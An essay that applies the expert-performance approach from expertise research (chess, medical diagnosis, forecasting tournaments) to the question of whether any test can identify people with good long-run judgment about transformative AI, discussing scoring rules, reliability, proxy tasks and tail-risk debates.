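# Representative tasks for measuring expert judgment about the future of AI

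## What the expert-performance approach demands of a task

In the psychology of expertise, a representative task is a standardised task that captures the essentials of performance in a domain, so that the people who do best on it also do best in the domain itself. The classic example is choosing a move in an unfamiliar chess position. The idea belongs to the expert-performance approach, a research programme that began with Ericsson and Smith's *Prospects and limits of the empirical study of expertise* (1991). Researchers who follow this approach call someone an expert only if that person repeatedly does better than others on such tasks, regardless of degrees, years of service or reputation.

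This standard is hard to apply to people who judge whether, when and how transformative AI will arrive, and with what outcome. Transformative AI means AI that would affect society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. We can call this kind of judgment "long-run AI judgment". Some people, such as AI researchers and forecasters with strong records on other subjects, have a reputation for being good at it. Testing whether they are better at it than a well-read outsider would require a task that reveals any difference. Ericsson and his colleagues worked out in some detail what such a task must be like, mostly by studying chess players, musicians, athletes and doctors.

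### Why experience and reputation dropped out

The older tradition in expertise research grew out of Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess players in the 1940s and the work of Herbert Simon and William Chase in the 1970s. It held that long experience produces expertise. Since performance is hard to measure in most fields, researchers compared novices with people who had long professional experience (typically over ten years), or whom colleagues had nominated as outstanding, or both. *The Measurement and Development of Professional Performance* (Ericsson, Perez and colleagues, 2009) explains that this approach fell out of favour because, when researchers measured performance directly, experience predicted it poorly.

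In medicine, more experience sometimes goes with worse performance. Older and more experienced doctors tend to follow accepted standards of treatment less closely, and heart patients are less likely to survive the longer ago their doctor graduated, after statistical controls for other relevant variables. The US Department of Defense had soldiers carry out samples of their actual jobs while trained observers checked each step. In data from more than 5,000 personnel, performance did not rise very much after the first year of work. Supervisors' ratings correlated with these hands-on scores at only about 0.2, which means they account for about 4% of the variation in the scores.

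Peer nomination is no more reliable. Ericsson (2018), in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, notes that people recognised by colleagues as experts are sometimes no better than novices at tasks central to their work, such as picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts. Agreement among experts is also a poor guide, because experts in some fields agree little. Expert auditors' assessments, for instance, differ more from one another than those of less experienced auditors.

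Past success doesn't establish expertise either. Ericsson and Charness (1994) report in *Expert Performance* that researchers who follow successful investors' later investments find no sustained superiority. They conclude that researchers have to demonstrate the superiority of recognised experts rather than assume it. Following Ericsson and Smith, they count as expert performance only superiority that appears repeatedly on a fixed set of representative tasks, and they add that it must be possible to give the tasks to anyone.

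### From everyday performance to a test

The expert-performance approach starts by finding people who consistently outperform others outside the laboratory, such as players who keep winning tournaments. This step requires an existing measure of performance. As a rule of thumb, Ericsson and Charness suggest that someone at least two standard deviations above the population average performs at an expert level, which in a bell-shaped distribution means roughly the top 2%. In chess, the title "expert" covers ratings from 2000 to 2199, two to three standard deviations above an average of 1600.

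The researchers then design tasks that bring out the same superiority under controlled conditions. They look for critical situations, in which the performer must act immediately and the right action can be established afterwards. They present a series of these situations, for instance as videos or simulations, to experts and less skilled people, and record how quickly and accurately each person responds. Harris and Eccles (2021), in *Training Derived from Expert Performers*, point out that the task can be the entire activity, such as a 100-metre sprint, or one component, such as returning a tennis serve. If researchers test only a component, the scores should agree with whatever overall ranking the domain already has.

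Reducing an activity to one component can remove what gives experts their advantage. Expert typists read well ahead of the letters they are typing, and their speed advantage virtually disappears if an experimenter prevents them from seeing the coming text. The altered task still looks like typing, but a researcher who relied on it would conclude that experts are hardly faster than other typists. Tests of basic abilities also miss expert skill. Elite athletes react much faster than others to situations from their own sport, yet their simple reaction times don't differ systematically from other people's. Ericsson and Charness therefore advise simplifying a task only as far as experts still outperform others on it, and they treat the required degree of realism as something to find out by experiment.

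Once a task reliably separates better performers from worse ones, researchers can investigate what produces the difference by recording response times and eye movements and by having people think aloud. If someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head mentions 144, then 72, then "720 plus 144", she is evidently using the method taught in schools rather than the shortcut of computing 30² − 6². Researchers using the same sort of analysis in tennis found that skilled players study the server's racquet and predict roughly where the ball will land before the server hits it.

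Finally, researchers use diaries, interviews and training experiments to study how people acquired the skill. The order matters because an account of how experts think or train is worth little if the people in the study don't perform better than others.

### Choosing a move

Tournament results are a good measure of chess skill. A player's Elo rating summarises results against other rated players, and under the usual formula someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. The rating can serve as what testing specialists call a criterion, an independent measure of success against which researchers check a test. But researchers can't use tournament results to compare how two players handle the same problem, because games rarely repeat beyond the opening moves.

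De Groot, himself a chess master, found a way round this. He took positions from the middle of games between masters, showed the same position to many players, and asked each of them to choose the next move while thinking aloud. Middle-game positions are important because a player may know an opening by heart.

The scoring relies on later analysis, which can establish the best chess move regardless of how famous the player is. One good choice proves little, because a weak player can find the right move by luck. But a player who keeps finding the best move in arbitrary positions has to be very strong, because playing chess consists of choosing moves. This makes the link between the task and the skill logical as well as statistical.

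The statistical connection is also close, but explaining how close requires two more terms. Reliability is the degree to which people's scores would repeat if they took the test again with similar items. If ten players finish in nearly the same order on two parallel sets of positions, reliability is high. A completely different order would mean the scores were mostly luck. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended skill.

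Van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2005), in *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise*, examined both with their Amsterdam Chess Test. Its five parts are a move-choice task (in two parallel versions), a move-prediction task, a position-recall task, and questionnaires on chess knowledge and motivation. They gave the test to a representative sample of active players and compared the results with criteria drawn from the Elo system. The test was very reliable and had high predictive validity. Including response speed further improved the match with the criteria, particularly on easy items. Ericsson and colleagues cite this work for the claim that 10 to 20 minutes of testing can approach the validity of measures based on 50 to 200 hours of tournament play.

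The task also lets researchers study how players choose a move. Charness showed one position to a club player rated 1657 and an expert rated 2004, and had both think aloud. The expert considered more continuations of the best move, a pawn advance, and followed some of them further. Players generally search more moves and search deeper as their skill increases, up to about the expert level, where both measures level off. The very best players still find better moves than players who are merely excellent, so they presumably represent the position differently in their minds.

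### Recalling a position

A test score can be valid for one purpose and nearly useless for another. During the Second World War, psychometric tests predicted which pilot candidates would drop out of an accelerated training programme. But according to a report that Ericsson and colleagues quote, none of these tests predicted "to any marked degree" how well the graduates performed in combat. Course completion was easy to record, but it was the wrong criterion for judging whether the tests could identify good combat pilots.

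A similar problem arises in chess. De Groot also showed players a position for between 2 and 15 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct it from memory. The best players replaced almost all the pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the skilled players' advantage almost disappeared. That advantage therefore comes from perceiving meaningful patterns, which are rare in random positions, and not simply from having a better memory.

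Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. For positions from real games, the groups differed in virtually every feature of their "chunks", the clusters of pieces that a person recalls together. Among the rated players, the size of the largest chunk also correlated with chess skill.

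Recall of chess positions is easier to score than move choice because nobody has to work out the best move, but people can become good at recall without becoming good at chess. Ericsson and Charness describe a college student with minimal knowledge of chess who practised the recall task for 50 hours and then matched the performance of chess masters. The student had learned to notice visually salient patterns around the edge of the board, whereas the masters attended to the central features that matter for choosing the next move.

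Recall correlates with chess skill among people who became good at recall by playing chess, but it was a misleading measure of skill for a person who became good at it another way. The same error can occur with any test that is only correlated with a skill, and the risk grows once people have a reason to train for the test. Moxley and Charness (2013), in *Meta-analysis of age and skill effects on recalling chess positions*, treat recall and best-move selection as separate tasks.

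### Diagnosis, and fields without a scoreboard

Medical diagnosis allows a similar test, though doctors have no equivalent of an Elo rating. A tester can take an old case in which later findings settled what was wrong with the patient, hand over the history and symptoms, and see who names the disease. The test takes minutes, even though the illness may have taken months to identify, because the tester already knows the answer. Ericsson notes that specialists are far more likely than advanced medical students to diagnose a disease correctly. This is compatible with the finding that doctors' performance can decline with years since graduation, because training in a specialism is different from spending more years in practice.

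Recall is a misleading measure of expertise here as well. Medical students who are told to memorise the information in a case match or surpass experts at reproducing it, but the experts are better at identifying the important details.

Harris and Eccles record the complaint that some domains have no easily quantifiable measure of performance, and that the definition of expertise is too restrictive to cover the full range of skilled work. This is a fair criticism of the approach's scope, since there may be real skill in fields where nobody has found a way to measure it. But reputation is still not a substitute in those fields, because nobody can check whether it is deserved without measuring performance.

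The better-known dispute over Ericsson's work is about practice. Ericsson held that accumulated deliberate practice, meaning effortful, goal-directed activity designed to improve performance, is enough to explain the major facts of expert performance. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2015), in *Rethinking Expertise*, disagree, arguing that genes and other personal traits also matter. They cite a meta-analysis of 88 studies in which deliberate practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games and only 1% in professions.

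Ullén and his colleagues describe the use of objective measures on standardised tasks without contesting it, and much of their own case depends on such measures. The dispute involves measurement only in that some of the research on practice they review gauges expertise by ratings or professional status, the kinds of evidence Ericsson and Smith wanted to get away from. Someone could accept everything Ullén and his colleagues say about talent and still want to identify experts by their performance.

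### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting also fits this approach, provided that the questions get answers. A probability forecast states how likely an event is, for example an 80% chance that a parliament passes a certain bill by July. When July comes, the bill has either passed or not, and the question is resolved, meaning that its outcome is known. Only resolved questions can be scored this way.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast that a bill will pass scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

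Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 50 events and about 35 of them happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being very informative. If it rains on 40 of 100 days, a forecaster who says 40% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Another forecaster says 70% on 50 of those days, 35 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are rainy. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.15, because the forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones.

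As with chess moves, performance on one item is very weak evidence of a person's skill. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a good forecaster says 80% while an ignorant one says 50%. One time in five, the event doesn't happen and the ignorant forecaster gets the better score. Over 25 independent questions of the same sort, the ignorant forecaster still comes out ahead about one time in twenty. Real differences between forecasters are usually smaller, so detecting them takes more questions.

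Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. They are forecasting's closest equivalent to rated chess players. If their advantage persists on new questions, they count as experts by Ericsson and Smith's definition, at least for that kind of question.

### The exclusion of unique events

Being spectacularly right once does not qualify as expert performance. Ericsson and Charness set aside anecdotes and unique events, including major artistic and scientific innovations, because they "cannot be repeatedly reproduced on demand". Their reason is methodological. An experimenter can't ask a scientist for another great discovery, or give the same problem to twenty other scientists to see how many solve it, so the discovery can't be used to compare people.

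For forecasts, the exclusion also helps keep luck from being mistaken for skill. If a hundred people each named a different year of the coming century for the arrival of transformative AI, and it did arrive within the century, one of them would be right regardless of what any of them knew. That person would probably become famous as a forecaster, even though one correct guess would be almost no evidence of skill.

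Ericsson and Charness rule out only the single achievement that has nothing to be averaged with. A unique event can still be one item in a test if there are enough other items that call on the same skill. Every middle-game position in de Groot's task was new to the players, and every election happens only once, but a tester can collect many positions or many elections, each with its own answer, and average performance across them.

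The exclusion may still leave room for measuring long-run AI judgment, although the central event can happen at most once and has not yet provided a criterion. Researchers can use a proxy task, which they can score now and offer as a stand-in for a judgment they cannot score. For example, they might ask people to forecast next year's AI results or predict how an experiment will turn out. Such a task could resemble choosing a chess move, in which case its best performers are the people to listen to, or it could resemble recalling a chess position. Chess researchers could tell the two apart because they had tournament ratings and could see what the trained student was doing.

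## Why long-run judgments about AI resist a representative task

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 10% has made several judgments. She has a view of what present AI systems can do. She expects research to produce certain results over the next few years and projects some trends beyond that. She has some idea of how companies, governments and everyone else would respond. Finally, she combines all this into a probability for an outcome that nobody has seen. She could be good at some of these judgments and poor at others.

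### Which parts a tester can score

Knowledge of present systems is the easiest to score. A tester asks people whether a particular system will solve a particular problem, then runs the system to find out. Predictions of research results take a little longer to score, since the tester has to describe an experiment and collect people's guesses before the results come out.

Testers can't score a projection of a trend until the forecast period ends. That wait is practical for next year's benchmark scores, but over fifteen years the main difficulty may be knowing whether the trend will continue at all, and a one-year forecast barely tests that. For social effects, scale is also a problem. A tester can find out next year whether people correctly predicted unemployment among programmers, but nobody has a track record of forecasting effects as large as those of transformative AI.

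A tester today can check only whether the numbers in the final combination are consistent with each other. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends such checks for cases where evidence of accuracy is hard to get. One error it describes is giving war a lower probability over the next three years than one's own year-by-year forecasts imply. But consistency is limited evidence of accuracy, because two people can each be consistent even if one puts the probability of the same event at 1% and the other at 60%.

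Karger and colleagues also show how to lay out a long-run judgment as a conditional tree, in which the answer to each question affects the forecasts for the next. Their example, with illustrative numbers, starts with a 50% chance that AI scores above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If it does, they put the chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 at 45%, and otherwise at 10%. The last question is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. The chance is 20% if both earlier events happen, 8% with the programming result alone, 5% with the growth alone and 1% with neither. Weighting each of these by the probability of getting there gives

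0.225 × 20% + 0.275 × 8% + 0.05 × 5% + 0.45 × 1% ≈ 7.4%.

A second forecaster might agree with the first about programming and growth but halve all four catastrophe figures, giving a total of 3.7%. In 2045 the two will have identical scores, because they disagree only about numbers that nobody can score before 2070.

### The missing criterion

The argument that nobody can find a representative task for long-run AI judgment goes like this:

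1. A task is representative only if success on it goes with success in the domain.
2. Showing that the two go together requires a criterion.
3. For transformative AI, the criterion will arrive once, late or never.
4. So nobody can show that any task is representative of long-run AI judgment.

Step 1 is hard to dispute because it is close to a definition, but it doesn't define success in this domain. One correct forecast is almost no evidence of skill, so success has to mean doing well over many judgments of the same kind, and somebody has to decide which judgments count as the same kind.

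Step 2 has exceptions, since the link between a task and a skill can be partly logical, as it is with choosing chess moves. A tester could try for such a link with AI by asking people how likely transformative AI is by 2050. This task is as realistic as possible, because it is the judgment we care about, but the tester would have no correct answer to score responses against. Chess analysts can establish the best move in a position without waiting for the game to end, whereas nobody can work out the correct probability for 2050 by examining the present state of AI.

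Psychologists who study judgment often have no correct answers to score against either. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) lists several reasons, including that no correct answer exists, that the records are confidential, or that the cases lie in the future. It notes that some researchers use expert judgments as the criterion instead. With AI, that would mean scoring people on how well they agree with those whose expertise is in doubt.

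Step 3 is right about the central event. A single outcome can't rank many forecasters, and it may come too late for a ranking to be useful. If the outcome is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Forecasts can also change what happens. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) point out in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that when people adjust their behaviour in response to a forecast, later events no longer show whether it was accurate. Their example is Anthony Fauci's warning in June 2020 that confirmed COVID-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day, which they interpret as a statement about what could happen if nobody acted. Similarly, a warning about AI that led governments to take precautions might look wrong twenty years later because the precautions worked.

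Many smaller events will happen before transformative AI does, however, and people's forecasts of those are some evidence of their long-run judgment. The argument also shows only that we lack proof. An existing test might already identify the people with the best long-run judgment without anyone being able to know it.

### Testing the parts separately

A tester who can't check a whole judgment could check parts of it, and give people credit for the whole if they do well on enough of the parts. Karger and colleagues describe a version of this in which forecasters who correctly predict early warning signs would earn some credibility about the long-run outcome. In 2015, experts nominated three such signs for a scenario in which rapid progress in AI causes major upheaval in white-collar employment by about 2040. The researchers had asked for signs that correlated highly with the outcome but not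 with one another, so that each would add information.

The supposed correlation with events in 2040 is itself a long-run judgment. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to ensure that people pick the signs well, and that nobody yet knows how fast the predictive links fade. They propose to select better questions by an "evidence ratio". This is the gap between people's average forecasts of a later event if the earlier event happens and if it doesn't, divided by how much individual forecasts vary within each case. In the tree above, the programming result moves the chance of rapid growth from 10% to 45%, a gap of 35 percentage points. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 10 points in each case, the ratio would be 3.5. For a deliberately useless question, whether the Red Sox will win baseball's World Series in 2030, the ratio is zero because rapid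 growth is 15% likely either way.

This is a sensible way to weed out irrelevant questions. But since the ratio comes entirely from forecasts, a mistaken belief that all the forecasters share would also get a high ratio.

Testing the parts of a long-run judgment separately also leaves out how a forecaster combines them. In the typing experiments, removing one feature of the task removed most of the experts' advantage, and something similar could happen here. An excellent record on research results, benchmark scores and next year's job market would show that a forecaster has real skill at three things a long-run judgment draws on, but not how well she weighs them against each other or judges systems that go well beyond anything in the data.

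Testing the parts is probably more useful for ruling people out. Someone who is repeatedly wrong about what current systems can do has a poor starting point for thinking about 2050, and we can know this without a way to score judgments about 2050.

### Similar cases

Another reply is to find cases that resemble transformative AI but already have outcomes, and to see who does well on those. This requires a principle for choosing the cases. The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought experimenters should sample tasks as carefully as they sample people. An experimenter who used whatever was convenient risked studying what he called "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". He called his approach to sampling tasks representative design, and he preferred to define a population of situations and draw from it at random.

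Dhami and colleagues describe how Brunswik tried this in 1944. For four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine and stopped her at random intervals to have her estimate the size of an object in view. After 180 such situations, Brunswik had some evidence of how well she judged sizes in her ordinary life, not just in a laboratory.

The choice of questions can affect what a study finds. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that people seemed overconfident on a selected set of general-knowledge questions, but not on questions built from items drawn at random from a defined class. The selected questions may also have been harder, so the interpretation is open to dispute. A forecasting test made of questions that happen to be easy to score could mislead in the same way.

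The arrival of transformative AI could belong to the population of new technologies, of scientific breakthroughs, or of upheavals like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, of which there are very few. A forecaster might do well on one of these populations and badly on another. Brunswik conceded that he had not defined his population precisely even for the student's objects, and Dhami and colleagues say that the theoretical problems of sampling remain unsolved.

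Suppose a tester settles on past technologies anyway and discovers who forecasts them well. To apply the result to AI, she has to know that AI resembles them in the ways that matter. Toxicologists who test a chemical on animals similarly need to know whether humans process it the same way, and Reiss (2017) mentions differences in digestive systems as one kind that would matter. But a toxicologist who knew enough about how humans process the chemical wouldn't need the animals. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Likewise, to know that skill at a stand-in task is relevant to transformative AI, the tester would need to know a good deal about what determines how transformative AI turns out. With enough of that knowledge, she could assess people's long-run forecasts without the test.

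The circle is a less serious problem than it looks. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, argues that it is a matter of degree and illustrates this with a simple case from microfinance. Small loans improve welfare in one population because households invest the money in durable goods, and older people tend to invest more of it. To predict the effect in a second population, a researcher needs to know people's ages there and have grounds for thinking that the mechanism is the same. The researcher doesn't have to try the loans there first, so the original study still contributes to the prediction. Khosrowi suggests measuring this contribution by asking how far the conclusion, or our confidence in it, would change if the original evidence were different or absent.

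If superforecasters had turned out to be no better than anyone else at geopolitics, most people would presumably take their views on AI less seriously. Their geopolitical record therefore has some relevance, but it's harder to say how much, because that depends on how closely geopolitical questions resemble questions about AI, which nobody has measured. Steel's way out of the circle is to compare the mechanisms in the two populations. Khosrowi describes this as a method for establishing that one thing affects another, as opposed to how strongly. Applied to forecasters, it might support a claim that frequent updating helps with AI questions too, but it wouldn't show whether the benefit is large enough to matter over thirty years.

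Economists use stand-ins for distant outcomes. Karger and colleagues cite work by Susan Athey and others, who used short-run measures that correlate with adult outcomes to estimate the effects of childhood programmes on adults. Economists can estimate such correlations because many children have already grown up, but there is no comparable set of completed AI transitions.

Without a representative task, estimates of how well accuracy holds up over time involve a lot of guesswork. In Karger and colleagues' projections, accuracy is multiplied by a constant factor for each unit increase in the square root of the number of years. If the factor is 0.75, a 25-year forecast keeps about 24% of short-run accuracy, and if it is 0.9, about 59%. They chose both factors as hypotheses. The value of a good short-run record depends heavily on which factor is closer to the truth, and on whether the same curve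 applies to AI at all.

### Arguing from a theory of the skill

If we knew what good long-run judgment consists of, we could design a task that requires it, even without a criterion. Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, suggested building artificial tasks with the same formal structure as the real one. This means matching the number of cues, how strongly each cue predicts the outcome, and how the cues correlate with one another. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which Hammond and others asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways from ten cues, such as lane width. The researchers could get the structure right because they had highway department records and seven years of accident rates. For transformative AI we have plenty of cues but no record of outcomes, so nobody can calculate how strongly any cue predicts them.

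Karger and colleagues propose practice in simulated worlds instead. Forecasters might work with one climate model that stays close to long-term trends and another that allows exponential change, and learn to distinguish stable systems from ones that can run out of control. Simulations have a great advantage, because a tester can run one a thousand times and see who does well on average. But the designer has to choose the rules. Someone who forecasts well in a simulation where AI speeds up its own development has shown that she understands that simulation, but whether the real world works that way is one of the main disagreements about AI. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer training from one subject to another.

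A theory of the skill also needs evidence. In Ericsson's approach, researchers develop theories by studying people who demonstrably perform better. Nobody has identified such people for long-run AI judgment, so a theory of how they think is a guess.

Karger and colleagues also reply that we may not need long-run accuracy so badly. They cite simulations in which policymakers could rely on short-run forecasts instead of long-run ones and still do acceptably well, provided they could change course when new data came in. If that holds for AI, the missing criterion matters less, because policymakers could rely mostly on forecasts that can be scored. People who worry about sudden or irreversible developments would deny that AI meets this condition.

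### Rare events and the 10% to 90% range

The best-known dispute about how far forecasting skill extends is about disasters. Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about extreme risks, attacked the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tail risk, the risk of events at the extreme end of a distribution. Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" in this role. They object that tournaments score people on whether something passes a threshold, while the damage depends on how far past the threshold it goes.

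Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the point in a formula. Let X be the size of a loss, K a threshold, and G the contribution that losses above K make to the average loss. Then

G = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx,

where the integral runs from K upwards. The first term is the probability of passing the threshold times the loss at the threshold. The integral adds the losses beyond it.

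The integral's size depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. With a 1% chance of a disaster that kills more than a million people, the first term is 10,000 deaths. If doubling the number of deaths makes a disaster eight times less likely (a tail exponent of 3), G is 15,000. If it makes a disaster only about 2.1 times less likely (an exponent of 1.1), G is 110,000. With an exponent of 1 or below, G is infinite. A forecaster who says 1% gets the same Brier score in all of these cases.

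Taleb and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the exponent for pandemic deaths below 1. A pandemic can't kill more people than there are, so the true average is finite, but it may depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the data. They say that even with an exponent of about 1.13, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations allow with a bell-shaped distribution.

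Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to assess tail risk. American intelligence agencies sponsored them to improve their analysts' answers to geopolitical questions that would resolve soon. The organisers chose questions about events that their question writers judged 10% to 90% likely, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013, because questions that nearly everyone gets right, or that nobody can answer better than chance, don't show who is more skilled. This is good test design for their purpose, but in Brunswik's terms the questions are a selected sample, which excludes most questions about catastrophe.

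Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb still needs probabilities. He accepts that some alarms are frivolous and limits his precautions to a certain class of systemic risks, but somebody has to decide which threats belong in that class. Otherwise, anyone with a sufficiently frightening story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Better forecasters can help because they catch more real threats for the same number of false alarms. In a hypothetical example based loosely on tournament data, superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both catch half of the real events, but superforecasters have a 16% false-alarm rate and ordinary forecasters have a 31% rate. Policymakers would then decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

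In their 2023 response, Taleb and colleagues deny that skill at estimating probabilities carries any information about the size of losses, and they doubt that it helps decision-makers much. They ask what difference it would make to refine the estimate for a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues had used a more favourable example, in which early warnings in late 2019 lead an American president to raise his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A change that large could clearly affect what a president does, but we lack evidence that tournament methods deliver such improvements for events that start at 1%.

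Tetlock and colleagues concede that "no one has ever tested" whether their methods of selecting and training people produce teams that can handle tail risks. They also say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the methods' benefit to fall toward zero as events get rarer.

Some arithmetic shows how hard such a test would be. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly gives each a 1% chance, and another gives each 0.1%. About 37% of the time none of the events happens, and the forecaster who understated the risk gets the better score. Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic scoring rule for low probabilities, because it gives a much heavier penalty for assigning a near-zero probability to something that then happens. That is an improvement, but it helps only if such events sometimes happen.

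How much of this applies to AI depends on the question. Taleb's point about magnitude is weakest for human extinction, because no loss of life can exceed it. The point is stronger for questions like whether AI will kill at least 10% of humanity, where a yes could mean anything from 10% to everyone. Transformative AI by 2050 may not be a tail event. If someone thinks it is 30% likely, it falls within the range of probabilities that tournaments cover, and the remaining problems are the long wait and the single outcome. People also disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is a tail event, since an estimate of 20% is within the tournament range and one of 0.1% is far below it.

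### What a weak link is worth

Some proxy tasks may have a real but weak connection to long-run AI judgment. If so, we can estimate how far above average high scorers would be on the target skill. We assume that proxy scores and the target skill follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each has a bell-shaped distribution and the average of one changes linearly with the other. People in the top tenth on the proxy average about 1.75 standard deviations above its mean. Multiplying 1.75 by the correlation between the proxy and the target skill gives their average on the target skill, also in standard deviations above the mean.

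If task scores have a correlation of 0.3 with long-run judgment, the top tenth of scorers average only about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean on long-run judgment, or about the 70th percentile. About 22% of them would also be in the top tenth for long-run judgment, compared with 10% of people picked at random. Nearly four-fifths of the people with the best long-run judgment would therefore miss the cut. If the correlation is zero, the top scorers are no better than average at long-run judgment.

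Unreliable measurement weakens the link further. If the two underlying skills correlate at 0.3 and the proxy test has a reliability of 0.6, the standard formula gives a correlation between test scores and the target skill of 0.3 × √0.6, or about 0.23. The top tenth of test scorers would then average only about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in the target skill.

An advantage of 0.4 or 0.5 could still be worth having if we were choosing a panel of fifty people and averaging their forecasts, but it would be a poor reason to believe one high scorer over someone who disagrees with her. The correlation of 0.3 is only an example, since nobody has measured it for any proxy task. It could be negative, for instance if a task rewarded people for assuming that next year will look like this year.

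### Three tests for a proxy task

A proxy task has to pass three tests before we can treat its best performers as experts in long-run AI judgment.

Reliable scores require enough questions, with sufficiently independent outcomes, to distinguish skill from luck. Fifty questions that all depend on whether one company releases a new model on time provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than fifty.

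The high scorers must also outperform a fair comparison. Beating people who made no effort, or who had less information, proves little. A fair comparison would include well-read outsiders with the same information and time, and simple methods such as extending the recent trend. Karger and colleagues point out that people have repeatedly found such methods hard to beat.

Finally, the advantage must carry over to the long-run judgment. The student who trained on recalling chess positions became much better at recall than other novices, but that didn't make the student a good chess player. We can't prove directly that an advantage carries over, so we need indirect evidence, for example whether the advantage holds up as forecasts reach further ahead or as the questions become less like the ones people trained on.

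## Tests of general forecasting ability

The best-developed proxy task for judgment about the long-run future of AI is short-run forecasting on other subjects. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the American intelligence community, launched a series of tournaments in which thousands of people forecast events such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September. Each tournament season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research groups, gave the title "superforecaster" to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year.

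### Whether accuracy lasts

*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015) reports that the top 2% stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. If they had only been lucky, they would have dropped back towards the average in the second year. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker et al., 2017) cites a finding that superforecasters' Brier scores were roughly 30% better than those of US intelligence analysts on the same questions.

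But after picking out the superforecasters, the organisers put them in elite teams, whose members shared more information than ordinary teams did and examined their successes and failures in more depth. The 2015 work concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Their continued success therefore doesn't show how much of their skill was individual.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) uses data on ordinary forecasters from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the 2018 season, 326 volunteers made forecasts on 188 geopolitical questions, which stayed open for 68 days on average. They could answer as many or as few as they liked. In 2019, 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made forecasts on 398 questions, which stayed open for 87 days on average. They had to make at least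 five forecasts in each weekly session. One question was whether the World Health Organization would declare an international health emergency before September 2018, and another was what the price of gold would be on a certain day.

The researchers split each season's questions into those that resolved earlier and those that resolved later, then compared people's accuracy on the two halves. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.40 for the volunteers and 0.54 to 0.66 for the paid workers, depending on how the researchers adjusted for difficulty, which varies between questions and falls as a question's deadline approaches. The most elaborate adjustment uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in many standardised exams, to give more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from poor ones.

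Accuracy on this kind of question seems to be a fairly stable trait, because the correlations would be close to zero if accuracy were pure luck. One season's score is still a noisy measure of that trait.

### Why a few questions can't rank people

How noisy the score is depends mainly on the number of questions. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of a test with n questions if we know r, the reliability of a single question:

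R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between people's scores on one question and their scores on another of the same kind. In forecasting, r is very low because luck largely determines who scores better on a single event. The table below assumes r = 0.05. The last two columns also assume that skill and luck follow bell-shaped distributions.

| Questions | Reliability | Chance that the better of two random people scores higher | Average score of the top 2% on a second test of the same length |
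|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 65% | 0.5 standard deviations above the mean |
| 20 | 0.51 | 75% | 1.2 |
| 38 | 0.67 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 87% | 2.0 |

The top 2% of forecasters on a first test average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the test's length. On a second test of the same length, they lose most of this lead if there are five questions but keep most of it if there are 100. This is why the Good Judgment Project's long seasons could identify people who continued to forecast well, and why getting the top score on five questions about AI is little evidence of forecasting skill.

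The value of 0.05 is illustrative but realistic. The paid workers in 2019 answered about 55 questions each, or about 27 in each half. Applying the formula in reverse to their correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 gives a single-question reliability of about 0.04 to 0.07. This is a rough check, since the workers didn't all answer the same questions.

The table also understates how hard it would be to tell which of two candidates for an expert panel is the better forecaster, because they probably differ less in skill than two people picked at random.

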